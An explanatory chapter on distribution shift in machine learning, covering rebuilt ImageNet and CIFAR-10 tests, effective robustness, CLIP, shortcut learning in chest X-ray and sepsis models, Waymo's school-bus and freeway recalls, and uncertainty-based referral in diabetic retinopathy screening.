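The new CIFAR-10 test set has 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the original dataset. Two graduate students did the work of the original student labellers. The new ImageNet test set has 10,000 pictures, chosen from those uploaded to the photo site Flickr in about the same years as the originals. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, picked out the pictures that showed the right object.

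The table shows the results for the best classifier on each original test and for an older, weaker one.

| Test | Classifier | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best in 2019 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet | Best in 2019 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

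Across all the classifiers, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues estimate that the ImageNet drop is equivalent to roughly five years of progress. Chance cannot explain a drop this large, since a score on 10,000 images is accurate to within about one percentage point.

Overfitting to the old test was a more serious possibility. For almost ten years, researchers had compared classifiers on the same test images and kept whatever scored best, so they might have tuned their designs to quirks of those images. If so, recent classifiers, which came from the most tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Recht and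 colleagues acknowledge that this comparison would miss overfitting that inflated every classifier's score equally, but they think the drop came mainly from differences between the old and new images.

### How the choice of pictures changed the result

At least ten workers judged each candidate picture for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its label. They built three test sets from the same pool, each with a different rule for choosing pictures.

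| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take pictures that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the pictures that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The reported drop of 11 to 14 points comes from the set in the first row. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, but changing the rule for selecting them moved the average score by about 14 points. The gap between the best and worst neural networks tested that came after AlexNet was about the same size.

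Even the matched set was harder than the original. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced this to chance in the workers' choices. They compare it to flipping coins from two piles, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and look like trick coins, but they will land heads only about half the time when flipped again. Similarly, the Flickr pool contained many unclear pictures, and some got a high selection frequency by luck.

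Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers, who selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the supposedly matched ones 80.7% of the time. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Most of the ImageNet drop therefore seems to come from pictures that are harder for the classifiers. The drop still shows a weakness in them, because people find the new pictures about as easy to label as the old ones, according to a study cited in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020).

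### Accuracy on the line

The steady relation between old and new scores is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the fit was 0.996 for ImageNet classifiers on the rebuilt test and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. It was looser, at 0.881, for photographs from wildlife cameras in new places.

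Changing a model's design, its training time or the number of training images only moved it along the line. Developers could therefore predict a new model's score on the shifted data from its ordinary test score alone.

The lines are straightest when both axes use a stretched scale, because accuracy can't rise above 100%. Recht and colleagues suggest how such a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill, and a classifier is more likely to be right when its skill exceeds the difficulty. If difficulty follows a normal distribution in both test sets, then

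Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal distribution into standard deviations, as in randomised smoothing, and u and v depend only on the two sets of images. If u is 1 and v is −0.4, a classifier with 84.1% accuracy on the old images gets 72.6% on the new ones, a drop of 11.5 points. A classifier with 97.7% accuracy on the old images gets 94.5% on the new ones, a drop of 3.2 points, although the images became harder by the same amount for both. A smaller drop is therefore weak evidence that the more accurate classifier is more robust.

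### Height above the line

Taori and colleagues proposed a measure that allows for this. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's accuracy on shifted data and the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

The two accuracies are for the ordinary test and the shifted test, and β is the line for standard models.

Suppose standard models lie on a line where the new accuracy is 1.1 times the old accuracy, minus 20 points. A standard model with 80% on the old test gets 68% on the new one, exactly as the line predicts, so its effective robustness is zero. Its developers then retrain it with a method meant to improve robustness, and the retrained model gets 70% on the old test and 61% on the new one. The line predicts 57% on the new test, so the retrained model's effective robustness is 4 points.

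However, the retrained model is 7 points worse on the new images than the model it replaced. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness, and a useful method has to improve both figures.

### Where the line fails

Under some shifts, plotting models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data does not produce a line. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from another hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar samples, accuracy on the new ones ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

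The line also broke down when they added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, with a fit of only 0.44. The fit rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as real images, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together. This agrees with their mathematical model, in which a line appears if the shift scales up the variation already in the data, but not if it adds variation in new directions.

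The same model assumes that the shift does not depend on the classifiers. If an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the shift, as with adversarial examples, the linear relationship need not hold.

Mistakes in the training labels can also break the line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found this in models trained on satellite photographs, some of which the researchers had mislabelled on purpose. The usual line returned when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

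### Artificial damage and natural shift

Collecting and labeling new photographs is expensive, so researchers often test robustness by adding blur, noise or simulated fog to existing ones. Taori and colleagues checked whether classifiers that do well on such tests also do well under natural shift, meaning differences between unmodified pictures. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The natural shifts included the rebuilt ImageNet test, photographs of objects at unusual angles, and frames from videos.

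Robustness to artificial damage correlated only weakly with effective robustness on the rebuilt test (0.24), and robustness to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation with it (−0.05). Most methods meant to improve robustness left a classifier on or near the line for natural shifts.

Adversarial training made classifiers more consistent across neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly. Its effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But the adversarially trained classifiers were less accurate to begin with, and on the hardest frames those of one common design were 8.5 points less accurate than the standard version on the first set and 0.7 points less accurate on the second. Adversarial training helped more clearly on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, where one adversarially trained model was 5.7 points more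 accurate than its standard version.

These mixed results are less surprising given what each method trains for. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a guarantee of robustness may depend on a threat model that natural shift does not follow. For example, a classifier trained to resist changes of 8/255 per pixel value has not been trained on chairs lying on their sides.

Training on much more data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, it reduced the drop on the rebuilt test from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model, trained on 300 times the usual amount of data, was still slightly below the line.

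### How CLIP rose above the line

In 2021, OpenAI presented CLIP, a model that was far more robust to natural shift. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and they learn to give matching pairs similar outputs. To classify a photograph, a user writes a description for each possible label, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the one that fits best. It can therefore classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

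*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted images by up to 75%. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, its accuracy fell by about 6 points, compared with 12 for most ImageNet classifiers.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so it was unclear which difference had made it robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes separately. They found the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on the pictures with captions and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. Both stayed close to the usual line, so learning from language did not itself make a model robust.

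They also trained a model on 15 million captioned web pictures without using a language model. It first learned from the images alone, then from labels found by a simple text search of the captions. It performed about as well as a CLIP model trained on the same data. Training set size could not be the explanation either, because earlier studies had found that randomly removing training images lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

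Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more varied training images. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers use a huge range of pictures without paying people to label them. The experiments are strong evidence that the choice of images matters, but weaker evidence that variety is the reason, since web pictures also differ from ImageNet's in other ways.

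*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally more robust than standard models only to natural shifts. CLIP's developers found that it read only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, worse than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels. Almost nothing in CLIP's training data looked like those digits. The developers wrote that CLIP does little to fix the underlying problem and instead relies on the assumption, which they called naive, that with enough data nothing will be unfamiliar.

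### Remedies for shift

More varied training data has the best record of improving robustness to distribution shift, but developers can lose the benefit when they specialise a model. When CLIP's developers fitted a new final layer to ImageNet's training images, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly and most of the effective robustness disappeared.

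The extra data probably also has to vary in the right way. Miller and colleagues found that starting from a model trained on ImageNet changed the line for wildlife cameras but not for satellite photographs. They suggest this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with a new camera position but not with pictures all taken from directly overhead.

If developers know where they will use a model, they can reweight the training images to match that setting, as described earlier for covariate shift.

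Another option is to train for the worst group. Developers divide the training data into groups, such as types of weather, and choose the parameters θ that give the lowest loss on whichever group does worst:

min over θ of max over groups g of E_g ℓ(f_θ(x), y)

Suppose 90% of road-sign images are clear and 10% are snowy. One classifier has a loss of 0.1 on clear images and 1.0 on snowy ones, for an average of 0.19. A second has losses of 0.2 and 0.5, for an average of 0.23. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it selects the first classifier, while worst-group training minimizes the highest group loss, so it selects the second. Worst-group training only protects against poor performance on groups that developers thought to define and have data for.

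A model can also adapt at test time. For example, it can measure the typical brightness and contrast of the new images and adjust its internal scaling to suit them, without labels. This can help if the whole batch has changed in the same way, but not with concept shift.

In a fair comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which Taori and colleagues cite, standard training did as well as or better than eight algorithms designed to learn from several settings and generalise to a new one. Taori and colleagues could not include worst-group training in their own comparison because they knew of no ready-made ImageNet models that used it.

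Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) report in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* that remedies for distribution shift in traffic prediction are usually tested on different kinds of shift, so nobody can tell which works best. They propose a common test that sorts existing driving scenes by some property and keeps the extreme ones out of the training data. In one version, they held out the 15% of scenes with the most road users that had no effect on the car, then deleted those road users. Four neural networks predicted final positions 21% to 27% less accurately than on familiar scenes. A crude predictor also got 12% worse, although the deletion could not have affected it because it ignores other road users. A good part of the networks' loss therefore probably came from harder scenes.

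### Tables and robots in 2026

Distribution shift also affects newer kinds of model, such as tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables of data such as loan records. After being trained on many tables, these models can handle a new one without further training by taking its labelled rows as part of their input. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on three tasks: predicting who votes in American elections, whether loans are repaid, and whether children have high levels of lead in their blood. In the voting task, the labelled rows came from most of the country and the test rows came from the South.

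They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Performance fell by between 0.003 and 0.060, with the largest drops when the lead model was tested on households with different levels of poverty from those it was trained on. Models that did better on familiar rows generally did better on unfamiliar ones too, much as the image classifiers did.

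Loza and colleagues write that every model got worse on every task, but their breakdown by type of training includes a few slight improvements. The loan result is also uncertain. They describe the shift in that task as a change in how common each outcome is, but that alone would leave ROC-AUC unchanged, so something else must have differed. Chance may also have played a part, because the familiar test set had only 278 rows.

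The losses are much larger for models that control robots. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 such models on tasks like putting a can of soup in a basket. Under the usual conditions, the models succeeded 63.8% to 98.5% of the time. Changing something before the task began, such as the camera or an object's position, lowered success rates by 25 to 42 points. Changes during the task, such as moving the basket, lowered them by 26.5 points on average.

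Some of the failures suggest that the robots were repeating familiar movements. They reached for the place where an object had usually been during training, made grasping motions after the object had been removed, and behaved almost the same when the instruction was meaningless.

The models' ordinary scores only roughly predicted these results. The two weakest models remained the weakest after the changes, but models that had succeeded at least 90% of the time fell to between 53% and 71% when the changes came before the task. Two models designed for robustness lost about as much as the others. So did a version of one model trained on an earlier set of altered tasks, which succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 59.3% for a similar version without that training. Because the researchers designed the changes themselves, the results may not predict how the robots would cope with the differences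 between real homes or factories.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Measuring distribution shift requires a comparison test that resembles the model's training data. Choosing one was simple when nearly every classifier was trained on ImageNet, but it is harder for CLIP, which was not.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of familiar test can change which models seem more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web pictures. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the familiar test, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when the familiar test was made from YFCC pictures. A model scores lower on a familiar test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts too low a score for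 it on the shifted test, and the model appears to do surprisingly well.

Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both familiar tests, fitting a plane instead of a line. In a similar comparison on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, ImageNet models had an effective robustness of 3.9 points when the prediction used only the CIFAR-10 score, but 0.6 when it used both scores. CLIP's advantage shrank as well. This is compatible with Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's robustness came from its training data, but it suggests that some of that apparent robustness came from measuring CLIP against other models' training set.

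Very large datasets may also contain the test pictures. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public set of web pictures used to train open versions of CLIP. It contained near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test made of black and white drawings, while ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 0.04% of them. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches it had seen a copy of, but only 35% of those with nothing similar in the training data.

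They then removed every training picture that was more similar to a test picture than anything in ImageNet was, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy fell only slightly, so close likenesses explain little of its overall performance. However, they measured similarity with a CLIP model, which could have missed likenesses that CLIP does not detect.

Both checks require access to the training data, or at least knowledge of where it came from. If a company keeps this secret, outsiders can't tell whether a high score means that the model generalises well or that the test resembled the training data. They can collect new test data after training ends, which rules out copies in the training data but not very similar examples.

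They can also look for weak areas within a test. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, grouped the questions in 19 language-model benchmarks by how similarly a model responded to them. On some benchmarks, accuracy varied so much between groups that the average was a poor summary. This method doesn't require knowledge of the training data, but it only covers the kinds of question that the benchmark's creators included.

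## Chest X-ray models and robotaxis: failures after deployment

A benchmark can reveal distribution shift before anyone depends on a model, but hospitals and taxi companies may discover a problem only when the system is in use, and then have to work out why it failed. Researchers explained much of why a pneumonia detector did worse at unfamiliar hospitals, but the causes of a series of mistakes by Waymo's driverless taxis are less clear.

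### A detector that could recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital or both. They kept X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana for testing. The three sources provided 158,323 images in total.

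The table gives each network's ROC-AUC, which here measures how well it ranks images with pneumonia above the others.

| Training images | New images from the same source | Other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Each of the first two networks did worse at the other's hospital than at its own. Their lower scores in Indiana could be due to chance, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

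Combining the two hospitals' images did not produce a much better detector, despite the score of 0.931. When Zech and colleagues tested this network on each hospital separately, it scored 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. The combined score was higher because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images. As a result, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the others came from NIH. A program that used only the hospital's name, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, scored 0.861.

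A network can benefit from this difference only if it can tell where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% confidence.

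To test whether networks use such clues, Zech and colleagues made five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was 5% in every set, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | ROC-AUC on both hospitals | ROC-AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
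| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from familiar hospitals and the worse they did on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict the diagnosis, although it doesn't show which details of the images they relied on.

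### Shortcut learning

Researchers call this shortcut learning. A model learns to rely on something that predicts the label in its training data but isn't reliably connected to what its developers want it to detect. An ordinary test won't expose the shortcut, because the test images come from the same hospitals and contain the same clue.

A model trained and used at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues worked out how the network told the X-rays apart only after looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with their colours inverted.

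Some shortcuts would go undetected even in a test at another hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A model could learn to look for the tube, and because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, it might score well at all of them. It could then miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has not yet been treated, when a diagnosis would be most useful.

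### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the medical records company Epic released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Several outside studies, including a 2021 validation by Andrew Wong and colleagues, found that it performed poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's ROC-AUC in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

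One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the model's predictions may have depended on their suspicions, much as an X-ray model's predictions might depend on the presence of a chest tube.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. The second version tended to do worse at large referral hospitals, whose patients had more complicated illnesses and often developed sepsis later in their stay.

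The model gives scores from 0 to 100, and the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the hospitals, even though each had adjusted the model to its own past patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases or get many more false alarms.

A high ROC-AUC also didn't mean that the alarms were reliable. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the model had its highest ROC-AUC, 0.92, only 20% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the ROC-AUC was 0.85, but 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Sepsis was about three and a half times as common among the Oregon patients in the analysis as among those at MetroHealth.

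### When a disease becomes rarer

The share of alarms that are correct depends on the model's sensitivity s (the share of sick patients it flags), its specificity c (the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag) and the prevalence p (the share of patients who are sick):

share of correct alarms = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 10% of patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are sick and the model flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so only 80 of the 170 patients it flags (47%) are sick.

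If the prevalence falls to 1%, only 10 of the 1,000 patients are sick and the model flags eight of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy patients. Now eight of its 107 alarms (7.5%) are correct.

Because this is pure label shift, the model still tells sick patients from healthy ones as well as before. Its sensitivity, specificity and ROC-AUC stay the same, so a hospital that tracked only those figures would see no change. But doctors who find that more than nine in ten alarms are false may start to ignore them. To restore precision to 47% without missing more cases, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.1%. Raising the threshold alone can't achieve this, because it would normally cause the model to miss more sick patients.

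Real hospitals usually differ in more than prevalence. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The labels also meant something different there, because the software that produced them counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

### Monitoring a model in use

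A model can also do worse on new data from the institution where it was trained. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 detector on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. The detector, which was trained on part of the first set, had a ROC-AUC of 0.76 on that set and 0.67 on the second, which covered a longer period of the pandemic.

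Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the sepsis model on its own patients, and cite research showing that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without doing so. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the model's first version in August 2025.

Monitoring is difficult because the model can influence the data that people use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture, such as a blood test for bacteria, and given antibiotics. If an alarm prompts a doctor to do both, a patient who would not otherwise have met the definition may meet it, and the alarm counts as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small in their study.

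The share of correct alarms also depends on how they are counted. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient may have dozens. When each patient was counted once, 13% to 26% of alarms were correct. When every score above the threshold counted as an alarm, and was correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, the share was only 2% to 4%.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has asked Waymo for monitoring data on its self-driving cars. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) told the company to explain how it checks that its cars obey the signals on school buses. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, nobody can tell whether 20 violations represent one failure in 50 encounters or one in 50,000.

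### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while students were getting off.

Waymo gave its own account that December in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Afterwards, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It had updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17.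 A recall of this kind is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, and the cars can stay on the road.

Schools in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 incidents, and Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

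NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes another incident, on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

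In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars to determine whether the fix had worked. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified occurred after Waymo finished the update. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

This shows that the update did not end the problem, but it may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, so later incidents could outnumber earlier ones even if each encounter with a bus had become much safer. The later incidents may also have different causes, as in January, when the car stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That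 could reflect better driving, but citations also depend on whether someone records the violation and acts on it.

### Floods, closed lanes and police officers

Waymo issued four more recalls between May and November 2026.

| Recall | Problem | Cars | Remedy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus was still signalling | 3,067 | Software update |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
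| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update |

The two freeway recalls followed similar events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on June 25, according to its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

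*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. One car also tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that Waymo described the recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

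### What the filings establish about the causes

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its NHTSA filings on school buses, floods and construction zones. The filings establish what the cars did, how many had the defect and what Waymo changed. The filings don't list distribution shift as a cause, and some details point to other explanations.

The school-bus problem began when Waymo changed its software, with no change in the roads. According to Waymo, the cars had stopped or begun to stop for the buses, so the error came later, when the software chose between staying still and getting out of the way. In the flood described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. Both mistakes seem to lie in how the car responded to what it detected. They could be closer to what CSET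 calls a specification problem, in which a system's objectives differ from what its designers wanted.

Distribution shift is a more plausible explanation for some of the construction-zone incidents. Waymo wrote that the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the zone. A zone with an unusual arrangement of cones and signs may differ from anything in the training data. But Waymo doesn't say how many incidents had each cause or what its training data contained, so outsiders can't test this explanation as Zech and colleagues did for the X-ray models.

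### The record against human drivers

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports Waymo's claim that, compared with human drivers, its cars have 80% fewer crashes that cause injury, 91% fewer that cause serious injury and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. According to Rivers, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes by September 2026.

These comparisons are the company's own. They are compatible with the recalls because a crash rate is an average over all driving, most of which doesn't involve school buses or closed lanes. A car could be far safer than a human driver overall and still handle a few rare situations worse. Passing a stopped bus also doesn't affect the crash rate unless the car hits something, so the figures don't directly measure how dangerous the behaviour is.

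Human drivers don't set a high standard either, as the five other vehicles in Austin showed. Waymo considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the first recall. But a comparison with human drivers is less reassuring for a fleet than for one driver, because every car with the same software may make the same mistake. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day.

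### Why rare situations are hard to test

Suppose Waymo's cars encounter a situation once every 100,000 miles, and the company wants to be 95% confident that they mishandle it less than once in 1,000 times. It would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. That would take about 300 million miles. At two million miles a week, the fleet's pace in October 2025 according to NHTSA, the test would last almost three years.

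A new software release can make miles driven on earlier versions less relevant. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but the school-bus problem appeared only with the August release. The first known incident was on September 22, within days of that release reaching most of the fleet.

Simulations and test tracks can produce rare situations much more often, but only those that the developers think to include. Developers might test a stopped school bus many times without including a case where the car's software classifies the car as blocking the bus.

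A fix can also be too narrow. The cars in Phoenix had missed signs on ramps, and those in the Bay Area entered construction zones from the next lane, between cones. Police officers slowing traffic may use neither signs nor cones, so software that recognises construction zones better might not help. Similarly, training KataGo on one kind of ring left it vulnerable to others, although Go researchers were searching for KataGo's weaknesses and nobody was searching for Waymo's in that way.

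Fixes that change a car's priorities are also hard to test fully. Waymo's school-bus update gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way, and its June update gave construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards. If a car has to balance 20 such considerations, 190 pairs could conflict, and correcting one leaves the other 189 untested. Changing one priority may also affect how the car behaves in situations it used to handle well, so developers have to repeat old tests as well as add new ones.

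## The retinal-scan classifier: whether a model knows when it may be wrong

A classifier that makes mistakes on unfamiliar inputs can still be useful if it passes doubtful cases to a person. This works only if its uncertainty tends to be high when its answer is wrong. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested this on classifiers for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina.

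### Referring doubtful scans

The training set had 35,126 American scans, which medical experts had graded from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced). The classifier had to pick out scans graded 2 or above, the point at which guidelines recommend sending a patient to an eye specialist. About one scan in five was positive.

Band and colleagues ranked the test scans by the classifier's uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain ones as if referring them to a doctor, and scored the classifier on the rest. For an ordinary network with two possible answers, the most uncertain scans are those with probabilities closest to 50%. If the uncertainty is informative, accuracy on the remaining scans should rise as more are set aside, whereas setting scans aside at random would leave accuracy about the same.

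They then repeated the test on 2,929 scans from India, where the patients and cameras were different. The table shows the results for an ordinary network.

| Scans referred | Accuracy, American | Accuracy, Indian | ROC-AUC, American | ROC-AUC, Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 86.2% | 0.874 | 0.922 |
| Most uncertain 50% | 95.9% | 87.6% | 0.911 | 0.801 |
| Most uncertain 70% | 96.5% | 85.4% | 0.949 | 0.554 |

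Referral worked well on the American scans but had no clear effect on accuracy for the Indian ones. With 70% of the Indian scans referred, the network ranked the remaining patients little better than chance. It could still be 85% accurate if, for example, it gave nearly all of them the same answer and that answer was usually right.

The first row does not show this problem. Before any referral, the network's ROC-AUC was higher on the Indian scans than on the American ones, so a hospital that checked only this figure might have concluded that the system was safe to use in India.

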